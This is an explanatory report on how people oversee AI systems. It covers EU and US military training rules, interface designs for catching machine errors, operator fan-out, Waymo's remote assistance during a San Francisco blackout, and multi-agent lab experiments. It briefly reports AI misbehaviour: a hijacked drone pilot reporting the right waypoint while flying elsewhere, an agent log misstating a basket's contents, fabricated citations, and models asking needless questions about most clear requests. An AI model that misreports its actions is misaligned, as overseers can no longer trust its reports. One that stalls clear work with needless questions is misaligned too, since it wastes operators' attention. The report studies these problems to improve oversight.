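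Article 4, as the EU adopted it in 2024, required both groups to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, organisations must now take measures to *support the development* of that literacy. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, from the law firm White & Case, describes the change as a softening. *EU AI Act* (2026), from AI Campus, a learning platform that welcomed the compromise, explains that employers don't have to guarantee that each individual reaches a particular level.

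The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The EU therefore wants the European Commission and the member states to help with training opportunities, information and examples of good practice. A board of national representatives is to recommend common objectives.

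The concern about small companies is reasonable, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements doesn't need the training of an air traffic controller. But the new wording also covers employers whose staff handle much more serious errors. Such an employer can offer a course that teaches operators nothing useful and still argue that it has complied.

Stricter rules apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14, in its 2024 wording, requires providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can do several things:

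- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover most of an operator's work with the machine itself. They come close to requiring operators to have a mental model of the machine's errors. They also cover the authority to act on that knowledge, without which it is of little use.

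These duties are not yet in force. The Omnibus delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to a timetable from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. Until then, the Act's main training requirement for operators of these systems is the general duty to support AI literacy.

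### What the Pentagon requires

The US military has had a more specific rule for longer. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, so it would not apply to an unarmed machine such as a drone that only takes photographs.

The clauses on operators, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, require that adequate training, procedures and doctrine be available. Operators and commanders must use them to understand how the system's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are "in realistic operational conditions". The department must review this material periodically. The weapon's interface must also be readily understandable to trained operators, so that they can make informed decisions about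 using it.

The phrase about realistic conditions improves on a general duty of literacy, because a crew that has only seen a system work on a clear day at a test range doesn't know its limits in smoke or under electronic attack. The directive also covers commanders, who decide whether to use a weapon but may never operate it. Few other rules cover people who need to know what to expect from a machine but don't operate it.

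The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump ordered the department in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also describes the order to rewrite it. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version seems to have been published by early October, so the 2023 clauses remain the latest available. Yearly reviews would suit machines that change quickly, though a single update to a machine can make an operator's knowledge of it out of date.

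### What the rules leave open

The European articles and the quoted clauses of the directive do not specify how many hours of training an operator needs, what a course must contain, or what standard operators must reach. The terms "sufficient", "necessary" and "adequate" leave those decisions to the employer or the department. Rules that cover thousands of different systems have to be somewhat vague, and a fixed number of hours would be a poor measure of whether someone can recognise a bad output.

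The lack of any requirement to test what operators have learned is more serious. An operator can explain automation bias and still fail to tell a misleading prediction from a sound one, which seems to have been the nursing students' problem. The rules also don't specify when an update is large enough to require new training, or oblige operators to tell colleagues about errors they find.

Researchers don't yet know everything this training should cover. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala et al., 2023) reproduces the National Academies committee's timetable for research on training. The committee wanted researchers to spend the first five years developing course content and testing whether traditional team training works for teams that include machines. It placed training that calibrates people's expectations of the machine six to ten years away,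 in the late 2020s or early 2030s, but European employers have had to organise training since 2025.

An employer could test its own course before that research is done by giving operators 40 past cases, including ten that the machine got wrong, and asking which outputs they would reject. The share of errors they catch and the share of correct outputs they reject would show whether they had learned where the machine fails or had only become more suspicious of it. Repeating the test with new cases after each update to the machine would show when the course needs to change.

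## Which interface designs help operators handle machine errors?

An interface can remind an operator that a machine handles some cases badly when such a case comes up, so she doesn't have to remember it from training weeks earlier. It can also show the machine's confidence level, make her think before she accepts an answer, let her correct it, and inform her teammates of errors. Researchers have tested designs for detecting errors far more than designs for informing teammates.

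### Anticipating errors with behaviour descriptions

The written descriptions of AI behaviour used in onboarding can also appear on the screen, next to the cases they concern. One example is a note that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested such notes with 225 online workers, who each labelled 30 items in one of three tasks. Some worked alone, some saw the answers of a simulated AI, and some saw the answers plus descriptions for ten of the items. The researchers told workers that the AI was 90% accurate. The AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, but only three of the ten that had descriptions.

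| Task | Cases with descriptions | Result with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference; people alone already got about 90% right |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Better than people alone and better than the AI alone |

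Workers who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than workers who saw only the AI's answers. The significant gains were over people who had no AI. On the woodpeckers, workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the descriptions prevented this, which is the best evidence that the descriptions themselves helped. With about 25 people per group, the experiments could easily have missed smaller benefits.

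In the review task, the whole gain came from ordinary reviews, where workers accepted more of the AI's answers. They did no better on the reviews with descriptions, probably because they didn't know what to do once they suspected an error. But because every review was either genuine or fake, a worker who always reversed the AI's answer on reviews with many exclamation marks would have been right four times out of five. Telling workers that the opposite answer is usually right might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

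The researchers recommend descriptions that give instructions, are easy to remember, and cover only common or serious failures, since people start to ignore messages that appear all the time. The descriptions didn't change how much workers trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect seen with the woodpeckers.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be right, as a percentage, a label or a phrase. It helps the operator decide which outputs to check. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), research from before large language models found that percentages could improve people's performance and help them match their trust to the machine's reliability.

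However, better calibration doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but left accuracy unchanged, because people couldn't tell right from wrong outputs that had the same score. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. If it marks every case as 95% certain, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to check. If it marks 800 cases as 99% certain and 200 as 79% certain, and both figures are accurate, about 42 of the 50 errors fall among the 200, so the operator knows to check those first. A buyer should therefore ask whether the scores are accurate on average and how well they separate good outputs from bad ones.

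*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports earlier findings that language models answering in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty.

A model's uncertainty can vary between claims in the same answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty displays help. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the less certain words shaded red. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

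| Display | Final answers that agreed with the model | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or faster. Shaded words made them agree with the model more often. The diagram of steps reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. If so, that is worrying, because people replaced an independent check with scores that came from the model itself and may have been overconfident.

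In an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, people relied less on a model's wrong answers when those answers began with "I'm not sure, but..." The impersonal wording "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

### When explanations increase overreliance

Operators can check an explanation for mistakes, which might make it a better guide than a number. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with supporting details, clickable sources or both.

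Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People who saw either were more confident in their own answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, but only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers did, so this result depends on only a few questions.

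These explanations give reasons to believe an answer but don't necessarily show how the model reached it. A model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so the extra detail is dangerous for someone who judges answers by fluency.

Explanations can reduce overreliance, but in five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises, they did so only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. For example, if a model cites a clause on page 12 to show that a contract allows cancellation, a lawyer can check this in seconds. If the explanation is that the clause is unusual for the industry, she would have to research the industry herself, and she may just accept it. Cited sources can also make an answer easier to check, but only if the operator opens them. Kim and colleagues warn that models sometimes cite sources that don't exist or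 don't support the claim.

### Making people decide first

An operator reads an explanation after she has seen the machine's answer. Other designs make her record her own judgement before the answer appears. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. Such measures, first used in fields like medicine and aviation, also include checklists, enforced pauses and having to explain why a suggestion might be wrong. In Morey and colleagues' experiment, misleading predictions caused nurses and students to misjudge patients whom others judged correctly without help. A nurse who had already rated the patient would at least notice that the prediction differed from her own rating.

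*AI Watchdog* reports that these designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single, self-contained decision. But in a study where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three of the designs failed, especially with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding first also takes time and creates false alarms. Suppose a nurse judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases before she sees a machine's answers. She is right 80% of the time and the machine 95%, and their errors are unrelated:

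| | Nurse right | Nurse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 |
| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 |

The nurse and the machine disagree on 230 cases. The machine is wrong in 40 of these, out of its 50 errors in total, and right in the other 190. If the nurse always keeps her own answer, 200 final answers are wrong, compared with 50 if she always accepts the machine's. To do better than the machine alone, she has to settle more than about 83% of the disagreements correctly when she looks again. She will catch fewer errors if she and the machine tend to get the same cases wrong.

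If operators must record their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer, 1,000 cases at a minute each take almost 17 hours. It makes more sense to require this only for the kinds of case that the machine often gets wrong, or where an error would do serious harm. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the designs that reduced overreliance the most were often frustrating to use. Workers who have to use such a design every day may start entering careless guesses just to see the machine's answer.

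### Checking the work of an agent

A language-model agent that browses the web may take dozens of steps, and any of them can go wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people supervising such an agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In one study, participants used the ordinary interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure.

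The researchers then tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist. The checklist showed which requirements the answer had met and what the agent had assumed, for instance that the family lived outside Washington state. It also took the longest to use. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The flowchart's design may also have contributed, since it showed little besides the agent's process, and participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable.

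For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full list of steps and compared this design with the ordinary interface. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model.

| | Ordinary interface | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken when participants caught an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

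With so few participants, the differences in accuracy and speed could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is only just statistically significant, but it is consistent with findings on other explanations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to it. They made the checklists by hand and copied the agent's mistakes into them, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had recorded it as met. A tick would be more trustworthy if it came from a check that didn't rely on the agent's own account.

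### Correcting errors

After noticing an error, the operator needs some way to act on it. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, reviewed earlier research and turned it into requirements for designers. Three of their themes matter most for corrections:

- Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and how far it has got.
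- Predictability means that they can see what it intends to do next and where the present course will lead.
- Directability means that they can redirect it, stop it, change its level of automation or take over.

If the drone crew's AI pilot displayed the altitude it was about to fly to, the photographer could correct a misread message before the aircraft climbed. The interface would need to show both the current and planned altitudes and include a control for changing the planned one.

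Operators cannot observe what a machine is doing if the display only repeats the machine's own reports. In the drone experiments, the hijacked pilot reported the right waypoint while flying to the wrong one. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that contained two, and the participant believed the log. Where possible, a status display should therefore take its data directly from the aircraft's instruments or the basket.

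McDermott and colleagues also want systems to fail gradually enough for people to recover. Uber's test car in Tempe failed abruptly, sounding its alert a fifth of a second before impact. McDermott and colleagues' guide explains how to adapt the requirements to a particular system, but it doesn't test whether teams that follow all of them handle errors better.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, drew 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. One is shared repair, in which the person and the agent both help clear up an error or misunderstanding. For example, an AI pilot that receives a message about two targets could show which altitude it has matched to each target, and the navigator could confirm the match or swap the altitudes. The navigator then doesn't have to learn a special way of writing to keep the pilot from guessing.

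The principle of shared repair, in which the user and the agent both adapt, rests mainly on one 2022 study by Foosherian and colleagues. The study looked at conversational agents that didn't understand a user's phrasing. Users liked it best when both sides adapted, next best when only the agent did, and least when only they did. This shows what users prefer, but not whether shared repair fixes more errors or works faster.

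Shared repair can also take up a lot of attention. The language models tested in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked needless questions about 82% to 93% of clear requests. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the operator would spend 41 to 47 minutes answering questions about 100 clear requests. A proposed standard, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), has the agent offer a few possible answers and use a default if nobody replies in time. This saves attention, but an absent operator approves the default without knowing it, so defaults suit only choices that are easy to reverse.

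Zhu and colleagues also recommend matching recovery to the type of failure. In one study they cite, agents that repeated themselves seemed less intelligent, while agents that gave incoherent replies sometimes became more likeable because people found them funny. In another, failing to act damaged trust less than acting wrongly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on preventing the more damaging kinds of error, including wrong actions.

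In many jobs, damage to trust is a poor measure of how much harm an error does. An omission can be serious, as when a hospital program never flags a dying patient. It would be better to match the remedy to what the operator can still do. She needs to be able to stop the machine and undo a wrong action, and after an omission she needs a list of what the machine skipped and a way to do it by hand. Many of the reviewed studies used scripted agents that predate large language models. Zhu and colleagues argue that their principles still apply because they concern the relationship between people and agents, which new technology doesn't change. This is convincing for a principle such as avoiding needless interruptions, but less so for findings about which errors people find amusing.

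### Changing how much the machine does

If a machine keeps making the same error, the operator may want to give it less to do. Adaptable automation lets her do this herself, while an adaptive system may return work to her after a set time, after a critical event, or when her performance or bodily signals suggest she needs the change.

According to the National Academies committee, periods of manual work have reduced workload and kept people more engaged. With adaptable automation, operators change the level of automation themselves, so they can prepare for the change. This approach can also produce more trust and better situation awareness, but changing the setting adds to their work.

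Some researchers therefore recommend a mixture. For instance, after the AI pilot misreads two messages, the system could offer to switch it to proposing altitudes, and the photographer could accept with one key. If nobody answered, a cautious design would make the switch anyway and tell both crew members, because an unapproved proposal does less harm than a wrong climb. The committee found too little research to say when such changes should happen or who should start them.

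A playbook lets the operator direct the machine more quickly. It is a set of preset behaviours, called plays, each known to achieve a particular goal. The operator picks a play and can set some of its details, and the machine fills in the rest. A drone crew might have a play called "repeat pass", in which the aircraft returns to the last target, flies over it at the altitude the photographer enters, and continues on its route. After a bad photograph, the crew could call this play instead of spelling out each step to a machine pilot that misreads messages.

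In experiments with military simulations, playbooks reduced workload, even when the plays didn't fit the conditions well. People found them easy to understand. Plays also give the team a shared vocabulary, so the navigator who hears "repeat pass" knows what the aircraft will do. In 2022, the committee reported that nobody had yet combined playbooks with deep-learning AI, and that the effect of playbooks on situation awareness needed more research. Saved instructions for a language-model agent resemble a play, but the agent may carry them out differently each time, which would remove much of the benefit.

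### Telling teammates

The experiments on behaviour descriptions, confidence displays, explanations and the web agent all tested one person at a time. There is much less evidence for designs meant to inform a whole team about a machine's errors.

A shared status display shows everyone what the machine is doing, at what level of automation, and which functions have failed, so the operator doesn't have to tell each colleague separately. But Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that access to the same information doesn't give people the same understanding, because a record can stay the same while the work changes. Suppose the drone crew's display carries the note "one target per message". If a developer fixes the AI pilot but the note stays up, the crew will keep splitting its messages unnecessarily. Each note should therefore show its date,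 the version of the machine it refers to, and the person who can remove it. Lindley and colleagues base their argument on earlier research, two small studies of teams and their own experience with AI agents, and they haven't yet tested their proposed framework.

Colleagues can learn where the machine fails from a record of operators' corrections, and the interface can make that record quick to keep. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 outputs, corrects 30 machine errors and wrongly overrides 38 correct outputs. If she spends ten seconds entering a reason on screen for each change, the record takes her about 11 minutes. But colleagues who read all 68 entries as machine errors would think the machine is much less accurate than it is. The record needs a second field, filled in later, for whether the override was right.

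Handover notes help people who weren't there when the machine failed. In the CHAP proposal, the outgoing operator lists the tasks, their status, the next action, anything that blocks it and any rules that apply. The next person must accept the handover before the tasks are transferred. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a similar note for an agent that gives up and passes its work to a person. The note would contain the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent failed, and the reason for the failure.

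*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes customer-service products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass a conversation from an AI agent to an employee, along with its history or a summary. None of the three is documented as testing whether the employee understands what they receive. A team could add such a test by having the person taking over first write down the machine's current fault and the next step. This would take about a minute per handover, which is reasonable for handing over a patient's care but probably too long for a question about a late parcel.

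### Redesigning one alert

A single alert can support most of an operator's job. Suppose that a hospital program scores 24 patients on a ward to show who is getting worse, and blood-test results stop reaching it. The nurse's screen shows "Data error". She can't tell whether to ignore one score or all of them. A more useful alert would answer four questions:

| Question | Text of the new alert |
|---|---|
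| What failed? | No blood-test results since 14:10. Scores for six patients (named) are out of date. |
| What still works? | Heart rate, breathing and blood pressure are arriving. The other 18 scores are current. |
| What can you do? | Open the six patients' results in the laboratory system and assess these patients yourself. |
| Who else needs to know? | The ward doctor and the next nurse on shift. Press to send them this alert. |

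The line about what still works matters because people tend to treat one failure as evidence about everything a machine does. Without that line, the nurse might stop using the 18 good scores. The line about what to do is there because people in the hotel review study knew that the AI was unreliable but didn't act on it. The last line lets the nurse warn her colleagues without writing a message. Each line follows from earlier findings, but no experiment described here has tested the four together.

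The new alert takes longer to deal with than the old one, so false alarms cost more. Suppose the connection drops ten times in a shift, and eight times it recovers by itself within five minutes. Looking up six patients takes the nurse three minutes, and each of two colleagues spends 30 seconds reading the message:

| When the alert interrupts | Alerts per shift | Nurse's time | Colleagues' time | Delay in a lasting failure |
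|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 30 min | 10 min | None |
| After five minutes | 2 | 6 min | 2 min | 5 min |

Waiting saves 32 minutes of staff time per shift, but the nurse may rely on an outdated score in the meantime. A compromise is to grey out the six scores immediately and interrupt her only if the fault lasts five minutes. She then sees a warning when she looks at one of these patients, and faults that clear sooner don't interrupt anyone's work.

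Interfaces for language-model agents also have to either alert the operator to an error immediately or wait to see whether the agent recovers. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collects 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web or editing documents. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, so an alert at every error would have been unnecessary about half the time. But if an agent is about to send a payment, the mistake may be impossible to reverse. The length of the delay should depend on whether someone can undo the agent's next action, and if that action is a payment, the interface should alert the operator immediately.

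All of these alerts require the system to detect that something is wrong. Missing blood tests leave an obvious gap in the data, but a program that has all its data and still gives a dying patient a low score will not set off any alert.

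## How many machines can one operator look after?

An operator with several machines gets alerts and requests from all of them, and while she deals with one, the others may have to wait. How many she can manage depends on how long each machine can work alone and how much of her time it takes when it needs attention.

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work well without attention. Combined with the time that each intervention takes, this gives the share of the operator's attention that one machine needs:

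attention demand = intervention time ÷ (neglect time + intervention time)

Fan-out is one divided by this share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ intervention time) + 1

Suppose a machine works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It takes up a tenth of the operator's attention, so she can look after ten such machines. The "plus one" in the formula is the machine she is helping while the other nine work.

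Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that an operator's fan-out rises when robots tolerate more neglect or need less interaction time. In the example, it rises to 19 if either the machine can work alone for 18 minutes or a better interface cuts each intervention to 30 seconds. Improving the interface can therefore increase fan-out as much as building a much more capable machine.

Looking after ten machines takes up the operator's whole shift, leaving her no time to log errors or warn colleagues, although both are part of her job. If she spends 15 seconds after each intervention telling someone what happened, her fan-out falls to about eight.

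### When every machine needs help at once

The formula is exact only if no two machines need help at the same time. If the ten machines need help exactly one minute apart, none of them waits. If all ten stop at once, the operator helps the first immediately, the second after one minute, and the last after nine. The average wait is four and a half minutes, even though each machine still needs only one minute of her time.

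Most of the time, requests arrive irregularly. In a standard queueing model, neglect times and intervention times vary at random around their averages (here, nine minutes and one minute). It gives these results:

| Machines per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait, random requests | Longest wait, all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 4 minutes |
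| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

An operator with five machines is idle about half the time, so a manager might give her five more. The average wait for her attention would then roughly quadruple. The longest wait would more than double, but the manager wouldn't notice that until something stopped all ten machines at once.

If ten machines fail independently and each needs help in one minute out of ten, all ten will need it in the same minute about once in 19,000 years. But machines of the same kind share software, networks and surroundings. If they all depend on a data link that fails once a year, the whole group stops once a year. An average based on independent failures therefore gives very little information about failures with a common cause. In their work on robot teams, Crandall and Cummings (2007) state openly that they assume the robots "perform independent tasks".

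Operators can share their machines. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA study, concerns teams of *m* remote pilots that manage *N* aircraft together. Sharing helps with random peaks, because any free pilot can take the next request, but it helps much less when a single cause affects many machines at once. If ten operators share 100 machines, all the machines stop, and each takes a minute to deal with, the last ten still wait nine minutes.

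An organisation that wants to be ready for this can replace neglect time in the formula with the longest wait it can tolerate:

machines per operator = (longest tolerable wait ÷ intervention time) + 1

The safe number of machines is the smaller of the ordinary fan-out and the number the formula allows. If a stopped car may block a junction for at most two minutes and each intervention takes one minute, an operator can look after three cars. If the machines draft reports that can wait an hour, the formula allows 61, but the ordinary fan-out still limits her to ten.

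### Workload in simulations

Requests also wait when the operator hasn't noticed them or needs time to understand them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, included these delays in a model of one person supervising several identical, independent drones. Including them reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay.

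Even when a highly automated system needed the operator only for exceptions, the time she lost to poor situation awareness reduced her predicted capacity by 36%. If the same percentages applied to the operator with ten machines, she could manage about six in the better case and three in the worse one. These figures come from a simulation of older drones, so the size of the reduction may differ for other machines. The cause probably applies to them too, because an operator who turns to a machine she has ignored for nine minutes has to find out what it has been doing.

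Other experiments suggest small numbers. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reviews research in which people tracked targets better with two vehicles but had difficulty managing three or more. In another simulation, one operator controlled four vehicles on a surveillance mission. The vehicles navigated by themselves and conditions were benign, yet the operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered most when communication was needed. In another study, operators neglected their machines when an unrelated task kept them busy.

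Workload also tends to rise when machines become less reliable, because operators take more manual control. Neglect time falls and interventions take longer, and both changes reduce fan-out. If neglect time falls from nine minutes to three and each intervention takes two minutes instead of one, fan-out drops from 10 to 2.5.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* argues that the search for the largest number of machines one operator can handle has distracted the field from how people and machines should divide the work. This criticism is fair, since the number depends heavily on the task and the level of automation, but employers still have to decide how many people to put on a shift.

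### Robotaxis in a power cut

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer questions that a car's software sends when its confidence is low, and the software can accept or reject their advice.

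If all 3,000 cars were on the road, a ratio of 43 cars per operator would suit cars that needed an average of one minute of help after every 42 minutes of driving alone. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the cars need more or less help than that. All seven firms that US Senator Edward J. Markey asked in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

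On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. In some cases, the delayed answers added to the congestion.

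At a meeting in January 2026, a Waymo representative repeated this explanation to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. He would not say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the commission's rules, though Waymo doubts that every one did. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

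The city recorded the effects on its own staff in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Combined with Waymo's account, it gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic signals go dark; Waymo reports no notable problems at first |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it |
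| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal; answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the return of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives most of its reports about stalled driverless cars |

The backlog contributed to the stoppages, since Waymo says that some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. But it can't explain all of them, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Waymo also says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as traffic and erratic drivers. The company hasn't published how many were due to unanswered requests, and the city had no access to the detailed reports that could show how long each stop lasted and where.

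Waymo's total counts stops, and with 829 vehicles in the area, many must have stopped more than once. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a March 2026 city hearing, instead says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

During the outage, the city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline.

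Even a remote agent with no queue of requests might have struggled to clear some streets. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers each car separately might tell one to proceed when it can't move until the car in front does, so someone has to see the whole group and decide which car goes first.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. The extra check takes little staff time with a small fleet, but once there are hundreds of cars in one city, a single power cut can cause more requests than the staff can answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and should reduce the number of requests they send. Marking a region is a good remedy when many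 requests have the same cause, because one human decision can replace hundreds of identical ones.

But it also removes some human checks at dark junctions. How much this reduces safety depends on how often an agent would have stopped a car from making a mistake. Agents also make mistakes themselves. According to the senator's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The company says its software can reject bad advice.

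A car that can wait safely needs less urgent help. Several companies told the senator that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. This gives staff longer to respond, but only if the car can get out of the way by itself, so a car stuck in the middle of a junction still needs help quickly.

The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies and update as their fleets grow. That seems reasonable, because a company that doubles both its cars and its remote staff keeps the same ratio but can block twice as many streets at once. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles, although it had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier. An outside planner would need to know how many agents can answer questions from a given city when the most cars there need help.

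### One scientist and five AI agents

Machines can also take over some of the checking. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which one scientist worked with AI agents for more than 50 hours in total. The team mapped thin films of nanoparticles by measuring one spot with X-rays and using the result to choose the next. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and visualised the results. All the agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8.

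An experiment like this usually needs three experts, and even a basic version used to take about six hours to set up at this instrument. With the agents, setup took around two hours. But the scientist could not have read everything the agents wrote, which came to about 6.6 million tokens (pieces of words). That is very roughly five million words, or more than 300 hours of reading.

Another AI system later went through the complete message logs and recorded each corrected error, along with who had introduced it and who had caught it. The totals for the three experiments are:

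| Participant | Errors introduced | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Four specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| No message introduced the error | 36 | – |
| **Total** | **392** | **392** |

The scientist caught 15% of the corrected errors overall, and 20%, 9% and 18% in the separate experiments. The agents caught the other 335, including many of their own. If the scientist had needed five minutes to find and explain each of these, it would have taken 28 hours, more than half of a 50-hour experiment. By correcting each other, the agents let one person supervise them for longer stretches.

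The scientist's errors were mostly slips, such as giving the wrong data folder or a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught nearly all of them. The scientist, in turn, often caught errors by looking at the plots and asking whether they made physical sense. In one case, the scientist had set the smallest step between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured spots were still 0.05 mm apart, because the program wasn't applying the setting.

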